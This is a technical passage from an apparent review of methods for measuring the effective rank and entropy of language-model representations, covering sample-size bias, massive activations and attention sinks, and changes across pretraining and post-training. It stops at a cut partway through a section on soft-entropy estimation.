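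The correction applies to the participation ratio, not to the entropy-based effective rank that most language-model studies use. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that the participation ratio is never larger than the entropy-based version when both use the same eigenvalue shares, and that the two are equal if all the non-zero shares are equal. The entropy-based version gives more weight to small eigenvalues, so it can need more inputs when there is a long tail of them, as Li and colleagues report for language models.

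No sample size is enough for every model. *LiDAR* (2023), which introduced the invariance measure of that name, compared effective ranks computed from 10,000 and 25,600 images. For one group of image models, the correlation between effective rank and accuracy was about 0.29 with the smaller sample and 0.28 with the larger. The paper concludes that 10,000 images may be enough. This is useful evidence for ranking image models, but the correlation can stay the same even if every estimate of effective rank is too low.

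A researcher can check whether the sample is large enough for a particular model by increasing it until the result levels off. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) did this with 50, 100 and 200 inputs. It measured a related rank, which counts the main directions in which alignment training shifts a model's representations. The rank levelled off at less than a quarter of the maximum that 200 inputs allow, so the sample size probably did not limit it.

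*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) counts the directions needed to cover 95% of the variation in a model's gradients. For three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the counts were 96, 100 and 107, each from only 200 texts. All three are about half the sample size, even though the models differ. The paper also describes a split-half check, which estimates the main directions separately from each half of the sample and compares them. The directions from the two halves did not agree well enough, so the paper treats the counts as descriptions of the sample and not as stable properties of the models.

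### Error bars

The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars, draws new samples of the original size from the data with replacement, so some inputs repeat and others are left out. It works poorly for ranks because a repeated input adds no new direction. A given input is missing from a bootstrap sample of $n$ with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* drew 200 bootstrap samples for each layer and found that their ranks centred on or below the rank of the full sample.

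Subsets without repeated inputs avoid this. With enough text, the researcher can divide it into several non-overlapping subsets and measure all of them at every checkpoint. The subsets should be the same size, because smaller ones give lower ranks.

Checkpoints are best compared within each subset. Suppose that five subsets have effective ranks of 110, 120, 122, 128 and 135 at one checkpoint, and 117, 126, 127, 134 and 141 at the next. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the rank rose by 5 to 7 in every subset. Each subset contains the same texts at both checkpoints, so the rise comes from the model, even though the differences between subsets come from the texts. Error bars computed across these subsets cover only the choice of texts from one source, not the variation between sources or between training runs with different random starting weights.

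### What fixed inputs do and do not solve

If every checkpoint processes the same reference inputs, a difference between two checkpoints must come from the weights, even if the estimates are wrong in absolute terms. Conklin and colleagues say that they estimate entropy only with respect to one sample, not the model's true distribution of representations, and that they hold the data constant so that the estimates are comparable. However, the error can still differ between checkpoints because it is larger when the true dimensionality is higher, as the table of sample sizes shows.

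Even when the inputs are fixed, the result still depends on which inputs were chosen. Suppose the two-neuron layer copies its input at an early checkpoint and then learns during training to triple the second coordinate, which multiplies that coordinate's variance by nine.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank on inputs with variances 1 and 1 | Effective rank on inputs with variances 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
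| Early: copies both coordinates | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Late: triples the second coordinate | 1.38 | 2.00 |

The same change in the weights looks like compression on one set of inputs and expansion on the other, and both measurements are correct. Adding more inputs to either set would make the curve for that set more precise but would not make the two curves agree, so the statement "the layer compressed" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

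Whether the model trained on the reference inputs can matter too, as the different results for VGG16 on training and test images showed.

### Baselines

Inputs that resemble each other tend to have similar representations in a network's first few layers, even if the weights are random. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) studies this effect in methods that compare two networks by their tables of similarities between representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such methods, describes a case in which two random networks scored as more alike than two networks trained for the same task. Matrix-based entropy is computed from the same kind of similarity table, so a low entropy in an early layer may mean only that the inputs were alike.

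An untrained network is one baseline, as it was for Spiridonov and colleagues' recoverability scores. The best untrained network to use is the training run's own starting checkpoint. If nobody saved it, the researcher can create several networks with random weights of the same scale.

The input embeddings provide another point of comparison. If a layer's entropy is low but the embeddings of the same tokens have equally low entropy, the layer has not lowered it. A language model's embeddings change during training, so the researcher has to measure their entropy at each checkpoint. A fixed alternative gives each distinct token its own vector, with all the vectors perpendicular to each other and equal in length. The uncentred matrix-based entropy is then the Shannon entropy of the token frequencies in the sample. The figure of 3.8 bits for the text with 50 repeated tokens came from this calculation.

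A baseline does not remove the dependence on inputs. In the example of the tripled coordinate, the input has an effective rank of 2 in one case and 1.38 in the other. Dividing the late layer's effective rank by the input's gives 0.69 in the first case and 1.45 in the second, so the rank still falls in one and rises in the other.

### A procedure

A researcher who wants to follow a language model through training could proceed as follows:

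1. Choose at least three sets of reference texts before looking at any curve. One should resemble the training data but not come from it. The others should be of clearly different kinds, such as code and a second language.
2. Cut all texts to the same length and save the exact tokens, so that every checkpoint receives identical inputs.
3. Decide which tokens to use. If the claim concerns whole texts, compute the curve for both last tokens and averages.
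4. Measure one early, one middle and one late checkpoint with increasing numbers of texts, and choose a number beyond which all three results barely change.
5. Divide each set into subsets of at least that size, and measure every subset at every checkpoint.
6. Plot the untrained network and the input embeddings alongside the layers, with a separate curve for each set of texts.

The researcher can report a broad change in the layer's geometry if effective rank falls on all the sets, the fall is larger than the variation between subsets, and the embeddings show no matching fall. If effective rank falls only on code, the claim should be limited to code. If it rises on some sets and falls on others, averaging them would hide this difference, which is the most informative part of the result. The next step is then to find out which directions the weights have stretched or shrunk.

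## When one token causes the drop in entropy

Even with well-chosen texts, a single token can determine the result. The best-known example is a fall in prompt entropy in the middle layers of language models. Prompt entropy measures how spread out the token representations are within one text.

### The fall in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy at every layer on Wikipedia text. In Pythia-410M, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, a pattern they call a compression valley. Larger Pythia models had deeper valleys. During training, the entropy of the middle layers fell steadily, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing.

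BERT, by contrast, which uses the words on both sides of each position, kept a high entropy throughout. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, had a flatter curve than Pythia's. Among five vision models, Skean and colleagues report a valley only in AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece in a fixed order.

They conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the ones before it, creates an information bottleneck. On this reading, the middle layers discard details the prediction does not need, and later layers expand what remains. They leave the cause to future research.

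### Massive activations and attention sinks

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop in entropy to the first token. Shwartz-Ziv, who ran the 2017 information-plane experiment with Tishby, co-wrote both this paper and the one by Skean and colleagues.

Many language models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. In the middle layers, a few numbers in this token's vector, called massive activations, can be thousands of times larger than is typical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that one or two early attention or feed-forward steps add these large values to the residual stream, and late steps cancel them with values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 such steps, the values appear at step 4 and disappear at step 62. *A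 Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks. Each attention head in a layer distributes weights over the current and earlier tokens, and its weights must add up to 1 even if no token is useful. Many heads then put most of their weight on an uninformative token, usually BOS, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define a layer's sink rate as the share of heads whose average weight on BOS is at least 0.3.

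The BOS token comes first, so it can attend only to itself. Its vector at a given layer and checkpoint is therefore the same for every text and carries no information about the words that follow.

### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

Let a text have $T$ tokens with vectors $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$, where $x_0$ belongs to the BOS token. Define:

- $M = \|x_0\|^2$, the squared length of the BOS vector;
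- $R = \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2$, the total squared length of the other vectors;
- $\theta_i$, the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$;
- $\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, which is 0 if all the other vectors are perpendicular to $x_0$ and 1 if they all lie along its line. It is unrelated to the order of the Rényi entropy.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the table of vectors satisfies

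$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

This holds because the left side is the largest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction, and the right side is their total along the direction of $x_0$.

All the vectors together have a squared length of $M + R$. With $c = M/R$, the largest eigenvalue share is therefore at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. The entropy is highest if the remaining $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other directions, which gives the bound

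$$S_1 \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1),$$

where $S_1$ is the matrix-based entropy of order 1 and $r$ is the number of non-zero singular values.

Suppose a text has 512 tokens, and the BOS vector has 99 times the total squared length of the other 511. Those 511 vectors are equally long, and all 512 are perpendicular to each other. Then $c = 99$, $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 0.99$. The entropy equals the bound, about 0.12 nats (units of the natural logarithm), against a maximum of ln 512 = 6.24. Removing the BOS row raises the entropy to ln 511, which also rounds to 6.24, and raises the effective rank from 1.13 to 511.

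In this example the BOS vector is about 225 times as long as each of the others. Other lengths give these values:

| Length of the BOS vector relative to each other vector | Entropy with BOS | Entropy without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.24 nats | 6.24 nats |
| 10 | 5.66 nats | 6.24 nats |
| 100 | 0.50 nats | 6.24 nats |
| 225 | 0.12 nats | 6.24 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 6.24 nats |

If the BOS vector grew in this way during training, prompt entropy would fall almost to zero although no other vector had changed.

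A dominant BOS vector also hides changes in the other tokens. If the other 511 vectors all collapsed onto one direction perpendicular to BOS, the entropy with BOS would fall only from 0.12 to 0.06 nats, while the entropy without it would fall from 6.24 to 0. Centring the table does not help, because the subtracted average row contains only 1/512 of the BOS vector.

### Evidence from trained models

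Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset through six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. In most of the models, the BOS vector's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at about the layer where entropy fell and the sink rate rose. In Gemma 7B, the other vectors shrank instead. They found a similar pattern on code, web text and harder mathematics.

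Across layers, changes in the BOS vector's length correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 ± 0.18, where ± gives the spread between models. LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its BOS vector was already very long in almost every layer, which left few changes to correlate. The correlation between BOS length and sink rate was weaker, at 0.58 ± 0.25. On 100 other texts, the bound almost matched the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M.

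All three effects were present by about step 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. The measurements come from a single text and skip from step 1 to step 1,000, so they don't show exactly when the effects began. But training does create the effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that one direction held up to 93% of the variance in a layer of trained Pythia-160M, but only about 4% to 5% in untrained copies.

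The most direct evidence that one token causes the drop is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a model's computation. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the BOS token. The BOS vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the sink rate fell from at least 0.85 to zero. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits in layers where it otherwise fell to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the entropy drop disappeared completely only when the researchers removed all of them.

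The paper gives the LLaMA3 values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy, which has a maximum of 1. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of 1.4, whereas half the maximum entropy for a 512-token text corresponds to an effective rank of about 23. The values are more likely to be normalised, because the BOS vector no longer dominates after the ablation.

### Whether the middle layers compress the text

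Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the drop reflects how a model organises computation across its layers. In their account, called Mix-Compress-Refine, roughly the first 20% of layers mix information between tokens. Massive activations then create sinks that limit further mixing, and the layers up to about 85% of the depth work with compressed representations. In the remaining layers, the vectors' lengths become similar again and the model refines its predictions. As support, they report that classifiers trained on hidden representations were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the depth, while next-token prediction improved up to the last layer.

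A sceptic can reply that the entropy describes little more than one row of the table. The ablation cannot settle this, because shortening a dominant row raises the entropy whether or not the other tokens are compressed. Several other findings favour the sceptic:

- Because of the rescaling before each step, a long BOS vector does not reduce the variety of the other tokens that a layer receives. Skean and colleagues found only mild compression after this rescaling and in the steps' outputs. The marked drop appeared once the model had added those outputs to the residual stream. They attribute it to noise filtering, but a single long vector would produce the same pattern.
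- Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers also beat the last layer on text tasks in BERT and Mamba, which have no comparable valley. Good performance in the middle layers therefore does not require one.
- Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra normalisation after each step. The extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 10.1 to 9.8, so prediction did not suffer. Attention sinks remained almost as common, which means that they do not depend on massive activations.

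Massive activations still matter in models that have learned to use them. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the dominant direction in Llama-3.1-8B with the overall average, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. When they used the average for each token's position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. The model needs the large value at the first position, but that value can be the same for every text. Such a fixed signal could help organise attention without any compression of the other tokens.

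The evidence therefore supports the claim that massive activations cause the measured drop, but it does not yet show that the middle layers compress the text. A researcher could test for compression by measuring the entropy of the tokens other than BOS at every layer, after scaling their vectors to equal length. If that entropy also falls in the middle layers and recovers later, the compression is not just an effect of the BOS row. A stronger test would repeat this on models trained with and without massive activations, such as those of Sun and colleagues. If massive activations cause compression, suppressing them should raise the entropy of the other tokens and reduce the middle layers' advantage on classification tasks.

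The size of massive activations also depends on training settings. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient about halves the peak. Two training runs could therefore have different prompt-entropy curves because their weight decay differed, rather than because the models learned different things.

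### Measuring with and without the outlier

The remedy is to compute the entropy three times: with all tokens, without the outlier, and with every vector divided by its length. After that division, one token in 512 can account for little more than 0.2% of the total by itself. The table gives all three entropies for 512-token texts in which each massive vector is 225 times as long as an ordinary one. The vectors are perpendicular unless stated otherwise.

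| Vectors in the text | All tokens | Without the first token | All tokens, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No massive vectors | 6.24 nats | 6.24 nats | 6.24 nats |
| First vector massive | 0.12 nats | 6.24 nats | 6.24 nats |
| First vector massive, all others along one direction | 0.06 nats | 0 nats | 0.01 nats |
| First vector and three others massive, all four along one direction | 0.03 nats | 0.04 nats | 6.23 nats |

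In the last row, leaving out the first token is not enough, and the same is true in some real models. Delisle and Tan pooled tokens from up to 128 short texts, centred them, and measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lay along one direction.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
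| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The result for Pythia matters because many training curves come from that family. Sun and colleagues note that full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations. Tokenisation can matter too. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, one direction still held 91.3% of the variance after they excluded the first position.

Researchers can instead remove every token whose vector exceeds a chosen length. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed tokens more than five times as long as the median. This excluded only 0.8% of tokens and reduced the largest direction's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Researchers need to check the cutoff at each layer, because a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing in layer 30 and left the share at 75%. When comparing checkpoints, they should exclude the same tokens from each one, including tokens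 that are outliers at only one.

Leaving out the BOS token may also explain an apparent conflict between two studies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions covered 50% to 90% of the variance in models with large activations in their middle layers, while other models needed hundreds of directions. Llama-3-8B was among the models that needed hundreds, and its activations were no larger than 30 to 40. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found massive activations on that model's BOS token. The results would agree if *Model Internal Sleuthing* did not include BOS in its measurements.

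A long BOS vector directly affects only tables that contain it. Li and colleagues use only last tokens, so the BOS row cannot explain the three phases in their training curves. Their tables could still contain outliers if some texts end in a full stop or line break with a massive activation.

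## Effective rank over a language model's training

Li and colleagues studied effective rank during language-model training in the most detail. They followed Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on texts from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and computed effective rank and the decay exponent α-ReQ from the last layer's vectors for the last token of each text.

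### The three phases

Effective rank changed direction twice in both families while the loss kept falling, and the decay exponent mirrored it.

| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| "Warmup" | Falls rapidly | The learning rate was still increasing |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Rises two- to threefold | The model's predictions came to match the statistics of short phrases |
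| "Compression-seeking" | Falls again | That match levelled off, and accuracy on factual questions rose sharply |

The names describe only the direction of the curve. Training minimises the prediction loss in all three phases, without optimising for higher or lower entropy.

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of training and then lower it gradually. The first phase coincided with that increase. A checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B from step 1,000 produced repetitive text that had little to do with its prompt, whereas one from step 920,000 wrote coherently. After that increase, the learning rate declined through the rest of training in both families, so a change in its direction cannot explain why effective rank first rose and later fell. But Li and colleagues used public checkpoints, so they could not test how effective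 rank would change under another schedule.

The three phases also appeared in intermediate layers. The number of phases may not be fixed, though, because effective rank in OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further rises and falls late in training. The error bars show variation across subsets of texts, not training runs, because Li and colleagues could not afford to retrain models of this size with new random starting weights.

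### What the models learned in each phase

To measure memorisation of short phrases, Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching run was at most five tokens long in about 89% of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the correct answers.

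The memorisation score rose during the expansion of effective rank, peaked towards the end of that phase, and then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ's science questions improved through both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer and then rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of its improvement came during the contraction.

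Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the contraction. The memorisation score directly supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because a model could also do better on TriviaQA by storing more facts, without making better use of long contexts.

They also report that SciQ accuracy was higher at checkpoints with lower effective rank, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. But accuracy rose during both later phases, while effective rank rose during the expansion and fell during the other phase. The correlation would therefore be positive for checkpoints from the expansion alone, and its overall sign depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The very small p-values are also hard to interpret, because successive checkpoints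 of one training run are not independent.

### A toy model with the same phases

Li and colleagues studied what could produce such a curve, using a model simple enough to analyse with equations. The model sorts inputs into classes, which stand for the possible next tokens.

1. The model multiplies each input $x$ by a matrix to get a short feature vector, $f(x) = \theta x$. This vector plays the role of the last hidden representation.
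2. A second matrix $W$ turns the features into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
3. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Language models use the same loss.
4. Some classes have many more examples than others, just as some words are much more common than others.
5. The feature vector has too few dimensions to give every class a direction of its own. Language models are in the same position, with far more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in a hidden representation.

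The inputs are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, so learning one example does not directly change the features of another. Let $F$ be the table of feature vectors, with one row per example, and let $A$ hold the prediction errors: the predicted probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct class. With learning rate $\eta$, a linear approximation of the loss gives

$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A,$$

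where the dot means the rate of change. If there are four classes and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, an example's errors are −0.75 for its own class and 0.25 for each of the others. Its features therefore move towards the weights of the correct class and away from the weights of the other three.

If training starts with $F^\top F = WW^\top$, the two sides stay equal. $F$ and $W$ then have the same singular values $\sigma_i$, and each of these changes according to

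$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i.$$

The factor $g_i$ measures how strongly the current errors push along direction $i$. At the start, its size depends mainly on the number of examples in the most common class. Li and colleagues derive from this that the model tends to learn common classes first and to store new information along directions that are already strong.

Growth in proportion to size does not lower effective rank by itself. If two singular values double together, their shares stay the same. The outcome depends on the factors $g_i$, as an example with two directions shows:

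| Change in the singular values | Effective rank before | Effective rank after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 become 4 and 2 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 and 1 become 3 and 2 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| 3 and 2 become 6 and 2 | 1.85 | 1.38 |

The equation therefore allows an expansion followed by a contraction but does not guarantee one. The evidence that both occur comes from a simulation.

In the simulation, the common classes separated first, while the main directions of $F$ and $W$ lined up. The features then spread out as the model became more confident about the common classes, and effective rank rose. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The model had no unused dimensions left, so it reused existing directions, mainly the strongest one. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value grew faster than the second, and effective rank fell.

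### When the contraction disappears

Li and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time.

| Version of the toy model | Effective rank after the initial phase |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, unequal classes, too few dimensions | Rises, then falls |
| The same, but with two examples of every class | Keeps rising |
| The same, but with three dimensions for four classes | Keeps rising |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Rises and quickly levels off |

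The squared-error version behaved this way with both equal and unequal classes. With unequal classes, it learned only the most common ones.

The third row, with three dimensions and four classes, shows that having fewer dimensions than classes is not quite enough to cause the contraction. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so three dimensions are enough to adjust the scores of four classes independently. With four classes, the contraction requires fewer than three dimensions.

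The toy model contains no grammar, facts or context, and its inputs have nothing in common, so it has no general rule to learn. Yet its effective rank follows the same course as a language model's. A rise and fall in effective rank can therefore result from the loss function and unequal token frequencies, without the model acquiring any particular ability. In a real model, the contraction might reflect little more than the late learning of rare tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA could rise in the same period because many answers are rare names, or because both changes happen late in training.

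This explanation of the real curves is possible but not established. A transformer's features are not a linear function of its input, and its examples do affect each other. The controls show that the contraction in the toy model requires unequal classes and a shortage of dimensions, but they don't show that the same is true in language models. A direct test would be to train small language models on artificial text with equally common tokens, or with a vocabulary small enough to fit the hidden dimensions, and check whether the contraction disappears.

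### Later studies of pretraining

Several studies from 2026 have looked for similar changes, mostly with other measures or other models. The closest to a replication is *Logic Before Language*, which applied the same two measures to last tokens in a 254-million-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Effective rank rose early and fell later, at different times in different layers, which matches the second and third phases. The study does not report an initial collapse, but it saved a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps, or about 400 million tokens, so it could have missed a short one.

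Three versions of the model had first trained on symbolic data: formal derivations, artificial bracket languages, or simple algorithms. The derivation and bracket versions ended with the same perplexity, 11.07, but the derivation version had a much lower effective rank for most of the run. It also scored 87.4% on a set of 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the bracket version. Effective rank therefore revealed a difference between the two that final perplexity did not, but the study trained each version only once on the full data, so it is unclear whether this difference explains the gap in accuracy.

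*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* measured the participation ratio of the token vectors within each of 96 long documents, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, and also found that it fell early in training and then recovered. The study left out the first few tokens of each document and any token with an unusually long vector, so massive activations cannot explain this result.

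Its measurements also show why a single value is a poor indicator of how far training has progressed. The study defined a region using the participation ratio and how far apart the documents lie relative to the spread within them. The later layers of fully trained models all fell in this region, as did those of Pythia-1.4B before any training. Those layers of Pythia-1.4B then left the region, and most returned between steps 256 and 512. Telling the untrained model from the trained one required examining how the two measures changed from layer to layer.

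The initial collapse depends on the weights a model starts with. In 156 networks with random weights, the later layers mostly had few dimensions when the starting weights were small and many when they were large. A network that starts with few dimensions has little room to collapse. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* found a related effect when it trained two copies of a model on time series. The copy with random weights collapsed in nearly all layers and then expanded. The copy that had already learned language seemed to skip the collapse, as its early and late layers lost rank while its middle layers gained it.

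A different measure also changes direction during training. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped representations by the token that came next, sorted these tokens into ten categories, and calculated the share of total variance that lay between categories. In Pythia models, this share jumped at steps 32 to 64 and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training, then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. Perplexity improved throughout. Abrahao then set four criteria in advance for OLMo-2, which met three. The share reached its low point after about the same number of tokens as in Pythia.

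This supports the broader finding that a model's geometry can reverse direction while its predictions keep improving, but it does not replicate the effective-rank curve, because variance between categories is a different quantity. The clearest exception is *NITP*, in which effective rank did not recover under ordinary training, possibly because a few very long vectors among the pooled tokens kept it low.

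### Which layers change most

Skean and colleagues measured Pythia-410M checkpoints and found that the middle layers changed most during training, while the earliest layers soon settled. They relate this early settling to the detokenisation hypothesis, which holds that early layers mainly convert tokens into a basic representation and need little further adjustment once they have learned to do this.

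The middle layers' prompt entropy falls steadily, while Li and colleagues' curve falls, rises and falls again. These results need not conflict, because prompt entropy describes the tokens within one text, whereas Li and colleagues measured last tokens across texts, and the two can change independently. The steady fall in prompt entropy may also reflect the growth of massive activations.

Their curvature measurement is less exposed to this problem. Curvature is the average angle between successive steps from token to token, and it also fell in the middle layers during training. An unusually long vector at the first position affects only one of these angles, and a later one affects at most three, so a few outliers cannot change the average much in a long text. This makes the curvature result better evidence that training reorganised the middle layers, though it does not show what the model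 gained from the change.

### Feed-forward layers and the choice of optimiser

All these measurements are of the vectors that one layer passes to the next. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) instead measures vectors inside the feed-forward step, which expands each token's vector to more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each number, and shrinks the result to the original size. The paper reports the spectral entropy and participation ratio of the expanded vectors before and after the nonlinear function, computed over all tokens in a batch.

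In GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters, the nonlinear function raised both measures throughout training. It can do this because it bends the data, so points along a straight line can end up on a curve that spans two or more dimensions. Jha and Reagen describe this as putting variance back into directions that the model was barely using.

Higher values went with lower validation loss, with correlations between −0.97 and −0.99 across the checkpoints of each run for the measures taken before the nonlinear function. Li and colleagues found that lower effective rank went with better SciQ accuracy, but the two studies measured different vectors. These GPT-2 models also trained on only 2.1 billion tokens, so their runs may have ended before any contraction began. Two quantities that both change steadily during a run will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other.

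Some comparisons between models are evidence against treating a high rank as a goal. Jha and Reagen removed the usual normalisation from GPT-2 and constrained the feed-forward weights in different ways. One constraint raised the participation ratio above 600 but gave a perplexity of 3.12. Another kept the ratio at about 200 and gave a better perplexity of 3.00.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had a large effect on the curves. Jha and Reagen compared three in a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters:

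- With AdamW, the long-standing default, the vectors in the early layers collapsed onto a few directions before the nonlinear function. The function then spread them out again, but only partly. Jha and Reagen call this "repair".
- With Muon, a newer method that balances the size of each update across directions, the vectors kept a high participation ratio and the nonlinear function had little to correct. They call this "refinement". Muon produced the highest participation ratio in the middle layers and the best perplexity.
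- Dion, a related method, came between the two in perplexity. It gave high participation ratios mainly in the early layers.

Li and colleagues found the three phases in Pythia and OLMo-2 models, which were all trained with AdamW, so part of the curve's shape could come from the optimiser. Repeating the measurements on models trained with Muon would show how much. Jha and Reagen also note that their measures do not directly predict performance on particular tasks.

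### Changes after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, a model that AI2 built from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to instructions | Rises steadily |
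| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one preferred to the other | Rises steadily |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored by an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct | Falls steadily |

They suggest that fine-tuning expands the representations because the model memorises individual examples, which makes it perform somewhat worse on other kinds of data. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations and measured the loss on another. With more pretraining, the loss on the first kind of conversation kept falling, while the loss on the second levelled off or rose slightly. They also compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on the second set. A language model judge preferred the answers of the model fine-tuned on the first set in 14% of cases at early checkpoints and 9% at late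 ones.

The later checkpoints had higher effective rank and were more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, and Li and colleagues connect the two. But they had also seen more text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of longer pretraining.

For reinforcement learning, they measured how varied the model's solutions were with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $N$ samples are correct, the estimate is

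$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

They drew 512 samples for each problem. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any $k$. A model that gets 2 of 512 samples right on every problem scores 6% at pass@16 but 75% at pass@256. Increasing $k$ therefore favors models that occasionally solve many problems over models that reliably solve fewer.

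After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model beat the starting model at pass@16 on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. At pass@256, the starting model and an intermediate checkpoint both did better than the trained model, which had become more reliable on some problems but solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. Effective rank fell during this training, and Li and colleagues suggest that a higher rank helps a model search more widely.

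The results fit that suggestion, but they come from one model that went through the three stages in a fixed order. Reinforcement learning could reduce both the variety of answers and the effective rank without either reduction causing the other. Li and colleagues caution that their findings are mainly correlational, and this applies to post-training as well as pretraining.

Researchers could start by measuring changes in a model's representations separately from changes in its predictions. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "spectral collapse" for a fall in effective rank or participation ratio on a fixed set of texts, and "functional collapse" for changes in the model's predictions, such as lower entropy or poorer calibration on unrelated text. With separate definitions, a researcher can find cases in which one occurs without the other.

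## Estimating how language models compress their input

Effective rank describes how widely a model's vectors spread out, but not how much information they contain about the text. Conklin and colleagues estimate this amount for language models with up to 32 billion parameters and plot the results on the information plane that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used for small classifiers in 2017.

The paper describes pretraining as lossy compression. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares a language model to an MP3 file, which saves space by leaving out sounds that people cannot hear. On this view, a model keeps what helps it predict text and discards the rest. The paper makes the stronger claim that the resulting compression is close to optimal.

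### The soft-entropy estimator

Binning every number in a vector, as researchers did in 2017, takes too much memory in a large model. With 50 bins, it takes 50 times as much memory as the vectors themselves. Clustering the vectors takes less memory, but a researcher would have to cluster them separately for each of the 64 layers of OLMo2 32B at each of 150 checkpoints, then process the text a second time.

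Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, had binned each dimension separately and averaged the entropies, which ignores relationships between dimensions. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis, replaced this with soft entropy, which needs only one pass through the text. For each layer, it works as follows:

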